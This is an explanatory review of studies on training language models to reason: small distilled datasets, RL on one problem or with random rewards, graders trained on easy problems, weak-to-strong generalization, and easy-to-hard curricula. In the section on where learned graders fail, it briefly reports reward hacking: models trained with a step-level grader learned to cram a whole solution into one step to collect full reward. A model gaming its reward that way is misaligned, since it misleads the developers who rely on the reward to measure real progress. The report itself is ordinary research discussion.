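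Replacing the solutions while keeping the questions had a large effect. Muennighoff and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write new solutions to the same 1,000 questions. Training on these raised their model's score from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2025. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 of their problems into five levels of quality. Training on the best instead of the worst added about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH500. The worst solutions listed basic steps with little explanation and rarely included any checks.

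The solutions don't have to be correct. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions in the s1 set. This suggests the student learns a way of working, such as writing at length and checking results, more than facts or methods. The student also needs to see how a solution ends. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the end of 74% of them, the student scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 instead of 50.0% and used three times as many tokens per question.

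The number of examples in a distilled set is a poor measure of the data involved. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was trained with RL on millions of samples. Training on a small set distilled from such a model transfers some of what the model learned, so these sets are most useful to a developer who has access to a better model than the one in training.

### What the starting model already knew

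Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the 817 LIMO examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. They attribute the difference to the newer model's better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. The older model can have gained at most 10 points on AIME from fine-tuning, compared with 41 for the newer one, so its lower final score there doesn't just reflect a weaker starting point.

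Both groups attribute their results to elicitation. LIMO's scores on Chinese exams fit this explanation. Its training set contained no Chinese, yet its score on China's 2024 high-school mathematics league rose from 27.3% to 75.4%.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

If a model already has the ability, even fewer examples might be enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on one problem. Each batch held 128 copies of the problem, and the model attempted each copy eight times.

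One training problem asks for the speed of the wind, given its pressure on a sail. The model could nearly solve it before training, answering 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts, which is more accurate than the 12.8 in the answer key. Training on this problem alone raised the model's best MATH500 score from 36.0% to 74.0%, while training on 1,209 problems gave 75.2%.

Most of that gain did not depend on a correct answer. When Wang and colleagues changed the required answer to 929725, the model still reached 64.4%. When they removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output, it reached 63.4%. They found that much of the improvement, both here and in training on the full set, came from fixing the format of the model's answers.

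### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept a normal set of training problems but replaced the reward. Before this training, the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH500. The table gives the gain from each reward.

| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
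| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from coin-toss rewards to a bias in the training algorithm. Without it, the effects of these rewards should cancel out on average, because a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. The bias arises because the algorithm limits how far each update can move a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% relative increase, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% cannot reach the limit because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Random updates would therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

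Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning as Python code, without running it. It was right in 60.9% of the answers that contained code and 28.0% of the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. This shift explains only part of the 21-point gain in the overall score. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have lifted the score by about 8 points, from 49.4% to 57.6%.

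Contamination may explain some of the rest. When Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each MATH500 question, it reproduced the remainder word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any question from LiveMathBench, a test newer than both. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math had acknowledged possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

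Weak baselines are another problem. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's chat template, the standard wrapping for a user's message, substantially lowered the untrained model's score, so part of the apparent gain was the model adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat the untrained model with a few examples in the prompt, a baseline that requires no training.

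Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists the bias in the algorithm, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations. It describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts and settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a newer experiment that also removed the problems, training models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. For Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. The prompt alone can apparently elicit useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

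### Results on new tests and other models

Most of the gains from spurious rewards, which are unrelated to correctness, disappear on new questions. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, each of these rewards changed the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Shao and colleagues also found that spurious rewards almost never improved Llama and OLMo models.

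The case for training on one problem is only slightly stronger. On AIME 2025, one problem raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 6.7% to 10.8%, while 1,209 problems raised it to 14.6%. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8% to 45.8% with one problem and to 43.2% with 1,209, so one problem worked at least as well, but neither gain was large. When Shao and colleagues repeated the method on other model families, it often gave no gain.

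The evidence for s1 and LIMO is stronger. AIME 2024 may be contaminated, because Wu and colleagues found that the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could complete 4 of its 30 questions when given the first 60% of the text. The model could complete none from AIME 2025, so memorised answers can't explain the scores on that test, where LIMO reached 44.6% and s1 reached 50.0% when trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. However, both groups' main results come from a single Qwen2.5 model, and the one older model that Ye and colleagues tried did poorly.

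### Large sets of worked solutions

Other researchers kept adding examples. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of distilled solutions. The table shows the scores of successive 7-billion-parameter models.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
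| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The last step added only a fifth more examples but raised the AIME 2025 score by almost 15 points, so most of the gain probably came from better questions and a different teacher. Guha and colleagues also compared sets by training the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each, and OpenThoughts3 beat both LIMO and the version of s1 with DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

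As with the small sets, choosing difficult questions helped and filtering out wrong answers did not. But drawing on the best one or two sources worked better than mixing many, which casts doubt on variety as a goal in itself. QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the tests.

Guha and colleagues also collected several solutions to each question, which made a data source at least 16 times larger. At 16 solutions per question, 1.2 million examples require only 75,000 questions. A shortage of hard questions is therefore less limiting than it would be if every example needed its own question, provided that a capable teacher model is available to write the solutions.

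The advantage of a large training set is less clear at 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek's model of that size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 49.6% on AIME 2025, while s1, trained on 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, scored 50.0%. On AIME 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues list two scores for DeepSeek's model, 58.3% and 72.6%, and 56.7% for their own.

### When a small set stops being enough

A 2026 survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough and that adding more sometimes lowers scores. The number of passes through the data may be part of the reason. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) holds the number of updates fixed and finds that many passes over a small set beat fewer passes over a large one. The best set size depended on the model and the data, and there is no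 known rule for predicting it. In other comparisons, such as those in OpenThoughts, larger sets also bring more updates, so the effect of more data can't be separated from the effect of more training.

Careful selection may also matter less than early results suggested. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies hard problems by how poorly a slightly altered copy of the model predicts the first 100 tokens of the solution. This method beat other selection methods by at most 1.7%, although it needed far fewer tokens from a strong model.

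Together, the experiments suggest that a small set is enough when the model already has the knowledge and skills the test requires and only needs to learn to apply them in long, careful reasoning.

Small models may not meet this condition. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning examples became repetitive and sometimes never stopped writing. Training the model to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to each possible next token worked better. These probabilities contain more information than the finished text.

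A model can also fail at a new kind of task despite training on many examples of another kind. The model trained on OpenThoughts3 learned from 1.2 million worked solutions in mathematics, code and science. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested it on tasks that require taking actions and responding to the results, such as repairing software and working at a command line. It averaged 0.6%, compared with 26.0% for Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model of similar size built for such tasks.

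## Graders trained on easy problems and tasks without checkable answers

The worked solutions in s1 came from a stronger model. For the hardest problems no stronger model exists, and people may be unable to write the solutions either. Developers could instead train a grader, a model that scores answers, on easy problems, where reliable labels are readily available. They could then use it to score another model's attempts at hard problems for which they have only the questions.

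Training graders on easy problems works only if judging transfers to harder problems better than solving does. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A solver has to find every step, and a hard problem may need one that no easy problem required, whereas a grader sees the steps already written out. Many of those steps, such as converting hours to seconds, are no harder to check in a difficult solution than in a simple one.

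### Outcome graders and process graders

An outcome grader gives one score to a whole solution, and a process grader scores each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that process graders need more high-quality training data. An outcome grader can learn from final answers alone, while a process grader needs a label for every step. People can write these labels, or a program can estimate them. To estimate a step's label, the program has a model finish the solution from that step several times and counts how often it reaches the known answer.

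Sun and colleagues often combine the step scores by multiplying them, so a single bad step can give the whole solution a low score. Ten steps that each have a 97% chance of being correct give a solution score of 0.74. If one of the ten has a 7% chance instead, the score falls to 0.05.

### From MATH levels 1–3 to levels 4–5

The MATH competition problems come in five levels of difficulty. Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and supplied solutions and answers for them, but supplied only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They fine-tuned Llemma, a base model specialised in mathematics, on the easy solutions, and trained a grader from the same base model on labels for easy problems. They used the grader either to choose among sampled answers or to reward the model in RL.

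They did this with two datasets. PRM800K contains GPT-4 solutions with steps labeled by people, and MetaMath contains ChatGPT solutions, for which the researchers estimated step labels automatically. The "human" demonstrations therefore came from stronger models. The researchers also made small use of answers to hard problems, since they chose when to stop RL by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels.

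They had the model write many solutions to each problem, added up the grader's scores for each final answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. One level 5 problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it travels 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours. The model answered 36 metres in 139 solutions and 10 metres, the correct length, in 99. A majority vote would pick 36 metres, but the grader's scores added up to 23.7 for 10 metres and only 11.3 for 36 metres.

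With 1,024 solutions per problem, this method brought the 34-billion-parameter model to 52.5% on MATH500. Majority voting among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%. The grader's advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, which is the study's best evidence that skill at judging solutions transfers to harder problems. The advantage was largest in algebra and precalculus and smallest in counting and probability. But the method can only select from answers the model produces, and for many level 5 problems no sample was correct.

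Outcome and process graders chose answers about equally well, though process graders did slightly better on hard problems. The outcome grader's outputs agreed more closely with the process grader's than with the answer key, which suggests that it had learned to recognise sound steps without step labels. Expensive step labels may therefore be unnecessary for this kind of transfer. Training a grader on both kinds of label gave the best results with PRM800K but no significant improvement with the automatic labels.

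The method also worked for programming. Sun and colleagues trained an outcome grader only on introductory problems from APPS, a coding benchmark, and had it choose among 16 programs. Its choices raised the share solved, compared with a single answer from the 34-billion-parameter model, from 21% to 30% for introductory problems, 6.0% to 10.7% for interview problems and 1% to 3% for competition problems. The relative improvement was larger on harder problems, although the increase in percentage points was smaller.

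A perfect grader choosing from 16 attempts per problem would have solved about 44% of the introductory problems and 18.3% of the interview problems. A single attempt solved 19% and 5.3%, and the actual grader achieved a little over 40% of the possible gain on both sets. Its training seems to have carried over well to interview problems, where scores were low because too few of the programs were correct.

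### What the RL results show

In the study's best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% on MATH500 after RL with the grader. The previous best method, which used training problems from all levels, scored 33.0%. The difference is five of the 500 problems, well within the standard error of about 2 points. The table separates easy and hard problems.

| Dataset and training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
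|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K: fine-tuning only | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| RL on easy questions with answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| RL on all questions with answers | 42.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| RL on all questions with easy answers and the grader | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath: fine-tuning only | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| RL on easy questions with answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| RL on all questions with answers | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
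| RL on all questions with easy answers and the grader | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

Most of the improvement from RL with the grader is on easy problems. The scores imply that MATH500 has 238 easy and 262 hard problems. RL added 23 correct answers on the easy problems and 3 on the hard ones with MetaMath, and 41 on the easy problems and 7 on the hard ones with PRM800K.

The results also don't establish that grading attempts at hard questions was useful. Sun and colleagues got the same three scores, 53.8%, 16.0% and 34.0%, when they used a different RL algorithm to train the MetaMath model on easy questions alone. When they added the hard questions, accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%.

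RL with the grader led to higher accuracy on hard problems than RL with correct answers to all the questions, by 11 problems with PRM800K and seven with MetaMath. This is perhaps because a weak model seldom solves a hard problem and so seldom earns the reward for a correct answer. In this experiment, a lack of answers to hard questions did not limit the model, but the model was weak. Later models such as s1 solve most of this test, so the study does not show how well graders transfer to problems that are hard for current models.

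### Unreliable labels instead of easy ones

A developer can also train on hard questions and accept that some of the labels will be wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied an extreme case in which a weak model labels the training data for a much stronger one. The weak model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Its labels cover the whole task but are unreliable, whereas Sun and colleagues used reliable labels for easy problems only.

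*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels and use it to label new examples. They fine-tune a large model on those labels, and for comparison they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated from the three test scores:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

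If the small model scores 60, and the large model scores 75 after training on the small model's labels and 90 after training on correct labels, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. The formula resembles the supervision gap recovered, but its baseline is the small model's score instead of the untrained model's. A PGR of 0 means the large model only matches the small one, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would after training on correct labels.

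A student model can outperform its teacher because even flawed labels can elicit abilities it already has, by indicating which task to perform. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model and recovered performance close to GPT-3.5's on language tasks. They did this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, so that it copies fewer of its teacher's mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels fell far short of GPT-4's full ability. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the work, the student generalised correctly even to hard problems that the small model had failed.

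Later theoretical work has identified limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces them mainly to the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and warns that too much training makes the student fit its teacher's errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that, under its assumptions, training directly on weak labels has a systematic bias, and so does using the strong model to improve the labels first. This suggests that more weakly labelled data would not remove the error. The size of the gap between teacher and student also matters. In experiments in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a teacher of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

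The largest reported gains are in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached a best PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. One of the successful methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies on knowledge the strong model already has. It finds a pattern inside the model that separates true from false statements, then gives little weight to training examples where this pattern contradicts the weak label.

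Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on other data, the best method reached 0.94 for judging mathematical answers and 0.47 for judging code. The code dataset also tests easy-to-hard transfer, because the training problems are easy to medium and some of the test problems are harder. This change in difficulty may explain the lower score, but Wen and colleagues also found that the student started out weaker on code. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, scores rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The search had allowed unlimited test submissions, and the methods may have been overfitted to the small models and datasets the agents used to develop them.

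### From mathematics to conversation

No program can check whether advice is helpful or an essay is well argued. Developers could train on checkable problems and hope that the benefit carries over, or use a grader trained on people's preferences. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using the same RL algorithm and about 5,000 training prompts in each run. The runs varied in their prompts (competition mathematics, questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat) and their reward (a check against the known answer, or a grader's score).

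The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model. HumanEval tests programming. The last two columns show win rates against versions of GPT-4 on open-ended requests, as judged by another language model.

| RL training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
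| Mathematics, grader | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, grader | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, grader | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved the chat scores, even though the answer check rewarded only correct final answers. Training on chat with a grader improved AlpacaEval scores about twice as much, and it raised mathematics scores as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were mathematical. The best chat results needed both a grader and open-ended prompts.

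Much of the transfer from mathematics to chat may come from learning to answer properly. A quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after RL on mathematics. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained far less from the same training. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%, while training on chat with the grader raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%.

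The chat scores also depend on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, the AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9% to 8.9% for the model trained on mathematics and from 61.2% to 21.9% for the model trained on chat. The model trained on chat still scored higher. Yin and colleagues do not report the untrained model's score with the second judge, so the gain from training on mathematics is measured with only one judge.

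The grader itself learned from a large set of human preferences. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that learned graders can give richer feedback on a target, but the target still comes from humans.

### Where learned graders fail

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested a mathematics grader on 750 answers to 250 problems that are difficult to check automatically. Half were problems that a small Llama model solved less than 5% of the time. With the most lenient cut-off, the grader accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. A strict cut-off reduced these figures to 62.4% and 18.1%. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

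Even if these error rates stay the same, they do more harm on harder problems, because fewer of the model's attempts are correct. When half of the attempts are correct, about 66% of the answers that pass the lenient cut-off are correct. When only a tenth are correct, that falls to 18%, or 28% with the strict cut-off, so RL would mostly reward mistakes with either one.

Language models used as graders can also be sensitive to how they are prompted. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as a grader of solutions to olympiad problems. On one set, its F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, ranged from 40.1 to 65.4 depending on how the prompt asked for the verdict. With the best prompt, 18.3% of its judgements were unusable.

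In RL, the model being trained can also exploit flaws in the reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward equal to the share of steps that a process grader accepts. Models learned to put the whole solution into a single step, which earned the full reward if the grader accepted it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for graders on advanced mathematics, reports that process graders used as RL rewards have brought only limited improvement over outcome graders, and attributes this to how researchers turn step scores into rewards.

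Better graders can narrow the gap. The *ScalePRM* experiments also trained process graders without known answers. Before RL, the model scored 9.6% on AIME 2024. RL with a grader that gives only scores raised this to 18.1%, RL with known answers to 22.7%, and RL with a grader that writes out its reasoning first to 26.7%. The reasoning grader's lead over known answers is about one problem in 30, but it also led on the five other tests.

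Tao and colleagues combined a checker with a grader. The checker sorts attempts into correct and incorrect, and the grader ranks them within each group. For example, rejected attempts might earn between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so the grader cannot score a rejected attempt above an accepted one. On problems that are hard to check, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 54.6% after RL with the grader alone, 57.1% with the checker alone and 66.3% with both. The checker needs a reference answer for every problem, which open-ended tasks don't have. For those tasks, developers can pay experts to write scoring rubrics.

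## Reinforcement learning on easy and hard problems

When a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need a learned grader or worked solutions, but it does need problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Much of the disagreement about whether easy or hard problems are better for training is about which problems meet this condition for a particular model.

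### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is one of the most common RL algorithms for language models. It handles each training problem in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the problem, often eight.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage.
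4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Some versions also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. A single correct answer among eight then has an advantage of about 2.6 instead of 0.875.

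If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance that all G answers are correct is p^G, and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. What remains is the chance of a usable group:

P(usable) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table gives the values for groups of eight.

| Pass rate | All correct | All wrong | Usable |
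|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 1% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.8% |

A model learns almost nothing from problems it almost always or almost never solves. Larger groups of attempts help, but at a pass rate of 0.1% the model would need about 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Many problems are this hard for small models. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, correctly answered fewer than half of the problems in a common training set when given 32 attempts at each.

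During training, an easy problem soon reaches a 100% pass rate and stops contributing, while a hard one may become solvable because the model has learned something from other problems. This kind of transfer is the only way easy problems can help with a problem the model has never solved.

### When the hardest tenth works best

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) tested which tenth of a problem set a developer should use for GRPO. The researchers measured each model's pass rate on every problem, using five attempts for GSM8K and ten for a puzzle about tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. They then trained on the tenth with the lowest pass rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth from the middle, or a random tenth. Each run used groups of eight responses and 1,000 updates.

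The table shows the gain on GSM8K in percentage points and the share of groups that were usable during training.

| Training problems | Qwen3-4B: gain | Qwen3-4B: usable | Llama-3.1-8B: gain | Llama-3.1-8B: usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 | 3.7% | 36.5 | 20.9% |
| Middle tenth | 26.7 | 24.5% | 39.4 | 42.0% |
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 | 34.1% | 40.3 | 55.2% |
| Random tenth | 29.5 | 19.0% | 39.4 | 39.3% |

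Training on the hardest tenth of problems gave the largest gain in every comparison, including those on the puzzle. Across models and training sets, the share of usable groups accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains. The choice of problems mattered much less for the Llama model, which started from a lower score and so still failed some of its easiest problems.

"Hard" here means hard relative to the other problems in the set. Pikus and colleagues did not exclude problems that the model never solved, but five attempts are too few to identify such problems reliably. If the true pass rate on a problem is 20%, the model has a 33% chance of failing all five. Since a third of Qwen3-4B's groups were usable, it must have solved many of its "hardest" problems during training.

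Some of the gains may also come from better answer formatting rather than better mathematics. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points on GSM8K, so it can't have started above 61%, which is low for an instruction-tuned model from 2025. Llama-2-70b, a base model from 2023, reached 56% with eight examples in its prompt. If some early failures came from the format of the answers, the "hardest" tenth would contain many of them, and training on it would fix them.

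A more difficult test provides little evidence either way. On 15 questions from the AIME competition, Qwen3-4B solved five (33.3%) within eight attempts before training and six (40.0%) after training on the hardest tenth.

Pikus and colleagues present their method as a way to spend a limited annotation budget. But measuring a pass rate requires the correct answers, so a developer can't use the method to decide which questions are worth paying an expert to answer. It is more useful for choosing among problems that already have answers, where it saves computation.

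### When easy tasks are enough

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) got large gains on hard tasks by training on easy ones. They trained agents, models that take a series of actions and respond to the results, in five simulated environments. In one of these, WebShop, the agent searches an online shop and clicks through its pages to buy a product that fits a description.

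They split the tasks in each environment into roughly equal easy and hard halves by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score over eight attempts at each task. They then trained this model with GRPO on one half or the other. The table shows its scores on hard test tasks and the supervision gap recovered (SGR), calculated from those scores.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy | Trained on hard | SGR |
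|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA (web search) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

On WebShop, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard tasks by 60.1 points, only 3.9 less than training on hard tasks did. Training on hard tasks still worked better in all five environments, although some of the differences are small given that the test sets had 38 to 280 hard tasks.

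These results are consistent with those of Pikus and colleagues if "easy" and "hard" are defined by pass rate. In ALFWorld, which gives a reward of 1 or 0, the untrained model solved 40.2% of the easy test tasks and 21.4% of the hard ones. If every task had the average pass rate for its difficulty level, 98% of groups of eight attempts would be usable for easy tasks and 85% for hard ones. By contrast, under 4% of groups were usable on the tenth of GSM8K that was easiest for Qwen3-4B. The "easy" agent tasks were therefore hard enough to learn from, and the model could already solve some of the "hard" ones before training. WebShop also gives partial credit, so a group in which every attempt fails can still contain different rewards and produce an update.

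Easy and hard tasks in the same environment use the same commands and kind of feedback, so an agent can apply what it learns about them on easy tasks to hard ones. In BabyAI, training a 3-billion-parameter model on easy tasks cut its average number of turns from 10.8 to 4.2.

Transfer to a different environment was far weaker. The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 3.4 points in environments where it had not trained. After the model trained in BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step, its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think it had come to rely on the list.

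### Schedules from easy to hard

If a model can't solve any hard problems at first, a developer can train it on easy ones and move to harder ones as it improves. Researchers call this schedule a curriculum. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) propose one called E2H Reasoner in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026.

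They divided tasks into four levels, from trivial to hard. In Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, the level depends on the length of the plan. In Countdown, where it combines given numbers to reach a target, the level depends on how many numbers there are. They used the existing difficulty labels for the MATH competition problems, and the model's error rate over 20 attempts for datasets without such information.

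Including easier tasks in RL training helped Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, solve hard ones. On Blocksworld, it solved none of the hard tasks before training or after RL on hard tasks alone. Adding medium and then easy tasks did not change this, but when the mix also included trivial tasks, it solved 21.1% of the hard ones. On MATH, the model solved 17.6% of the hard problems before training. RL on hard problems alone raised this to 38.2%, and RL on all four difficulty levels raised it to 46.3%.

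Parashar and colleagues then compared training schedules. An equal mix samples all four difficulty levels at the same rate throughout, while a staged curriculum finishes one level before starting the next. Their cosine schedule shifts gradually from easy to hard. Their Gaussian schedule can shift much faster, depending on its settings for speed (β) and for how widely it spreads training across neighbouring levels (σ).

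The table shows the percentage of hard tasks that the same model solved.

| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| Equal mix | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| Staged | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian (β = 0.25, σ = 0.75) | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian (β = 0.5, σ = 0.5) | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian (β = 0.75, σ = 0.25) | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |

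The cosine schedule failed on Blocksworld because it kept sampling easy tasks for too long. A quarter of the way through training, its formula still gives trivial tasks 43% of the samples and hard ones 7%, while the best Gaussian schedule for Blocksworld gives them 1% and 27%. Parashar and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, in which the model learns short answers and simple patterns that are enough for trivial tasks but not for hard ones.

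Easy tasks also waste attempts once the model always solves them, because every attempt in each group is then correct. The cosine schedule reached 96.4% on medium Blocksworld tasks with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups without mixed results, but only 15.5% with ordinary GRPO. This gap suggests that the waste matters, since discarding unusable groups should not have made so much difference if overfitting were the whole explanation.

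The evidence that easy tasks can make hard ones learnable is stronger than the evidence for any particular schedule. The best settings for Blocksworld did little for Countdown, and the main comparison reports the best of three Gaussian settings for each task. The equal mix scores 26.3% on Blocksworld in one table and 21.1% in another, a difference almost as large as the Gaussian schedule's lead over the higher figure. Another method, which concentrates on problems with a pass rate near 50%, reached only 13.8% on hard Blocksworld tasks. Such problems produce the most usable groups, and a usable group guarantees an update, but the update may not teach the skill required for harder problems.

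Parashar and colleagues also argue mathematically that a curriculum can need fewer samples overall. In their three-stage example, the two easier stages together use 77% as many samples as the last stage. The curriculum therefore needs fewer samples if learning the hard task directly would take more than 1.77 times as many as the last stage. They assume a factor of 1.8, so the curriculum needs only slightly fewer samples in their example, and the true factor will differ from task to task.

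### When easy problems get in the way

Qu and colleagues found that mixing in easy problems can hinder progress on hard ones. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 competition problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts, either alone or with 256 easier problems that it solved about 30% or 60% of the time. With the easier problems, the share of hard problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose faster at first but levelled off lower than with hard problems alone.

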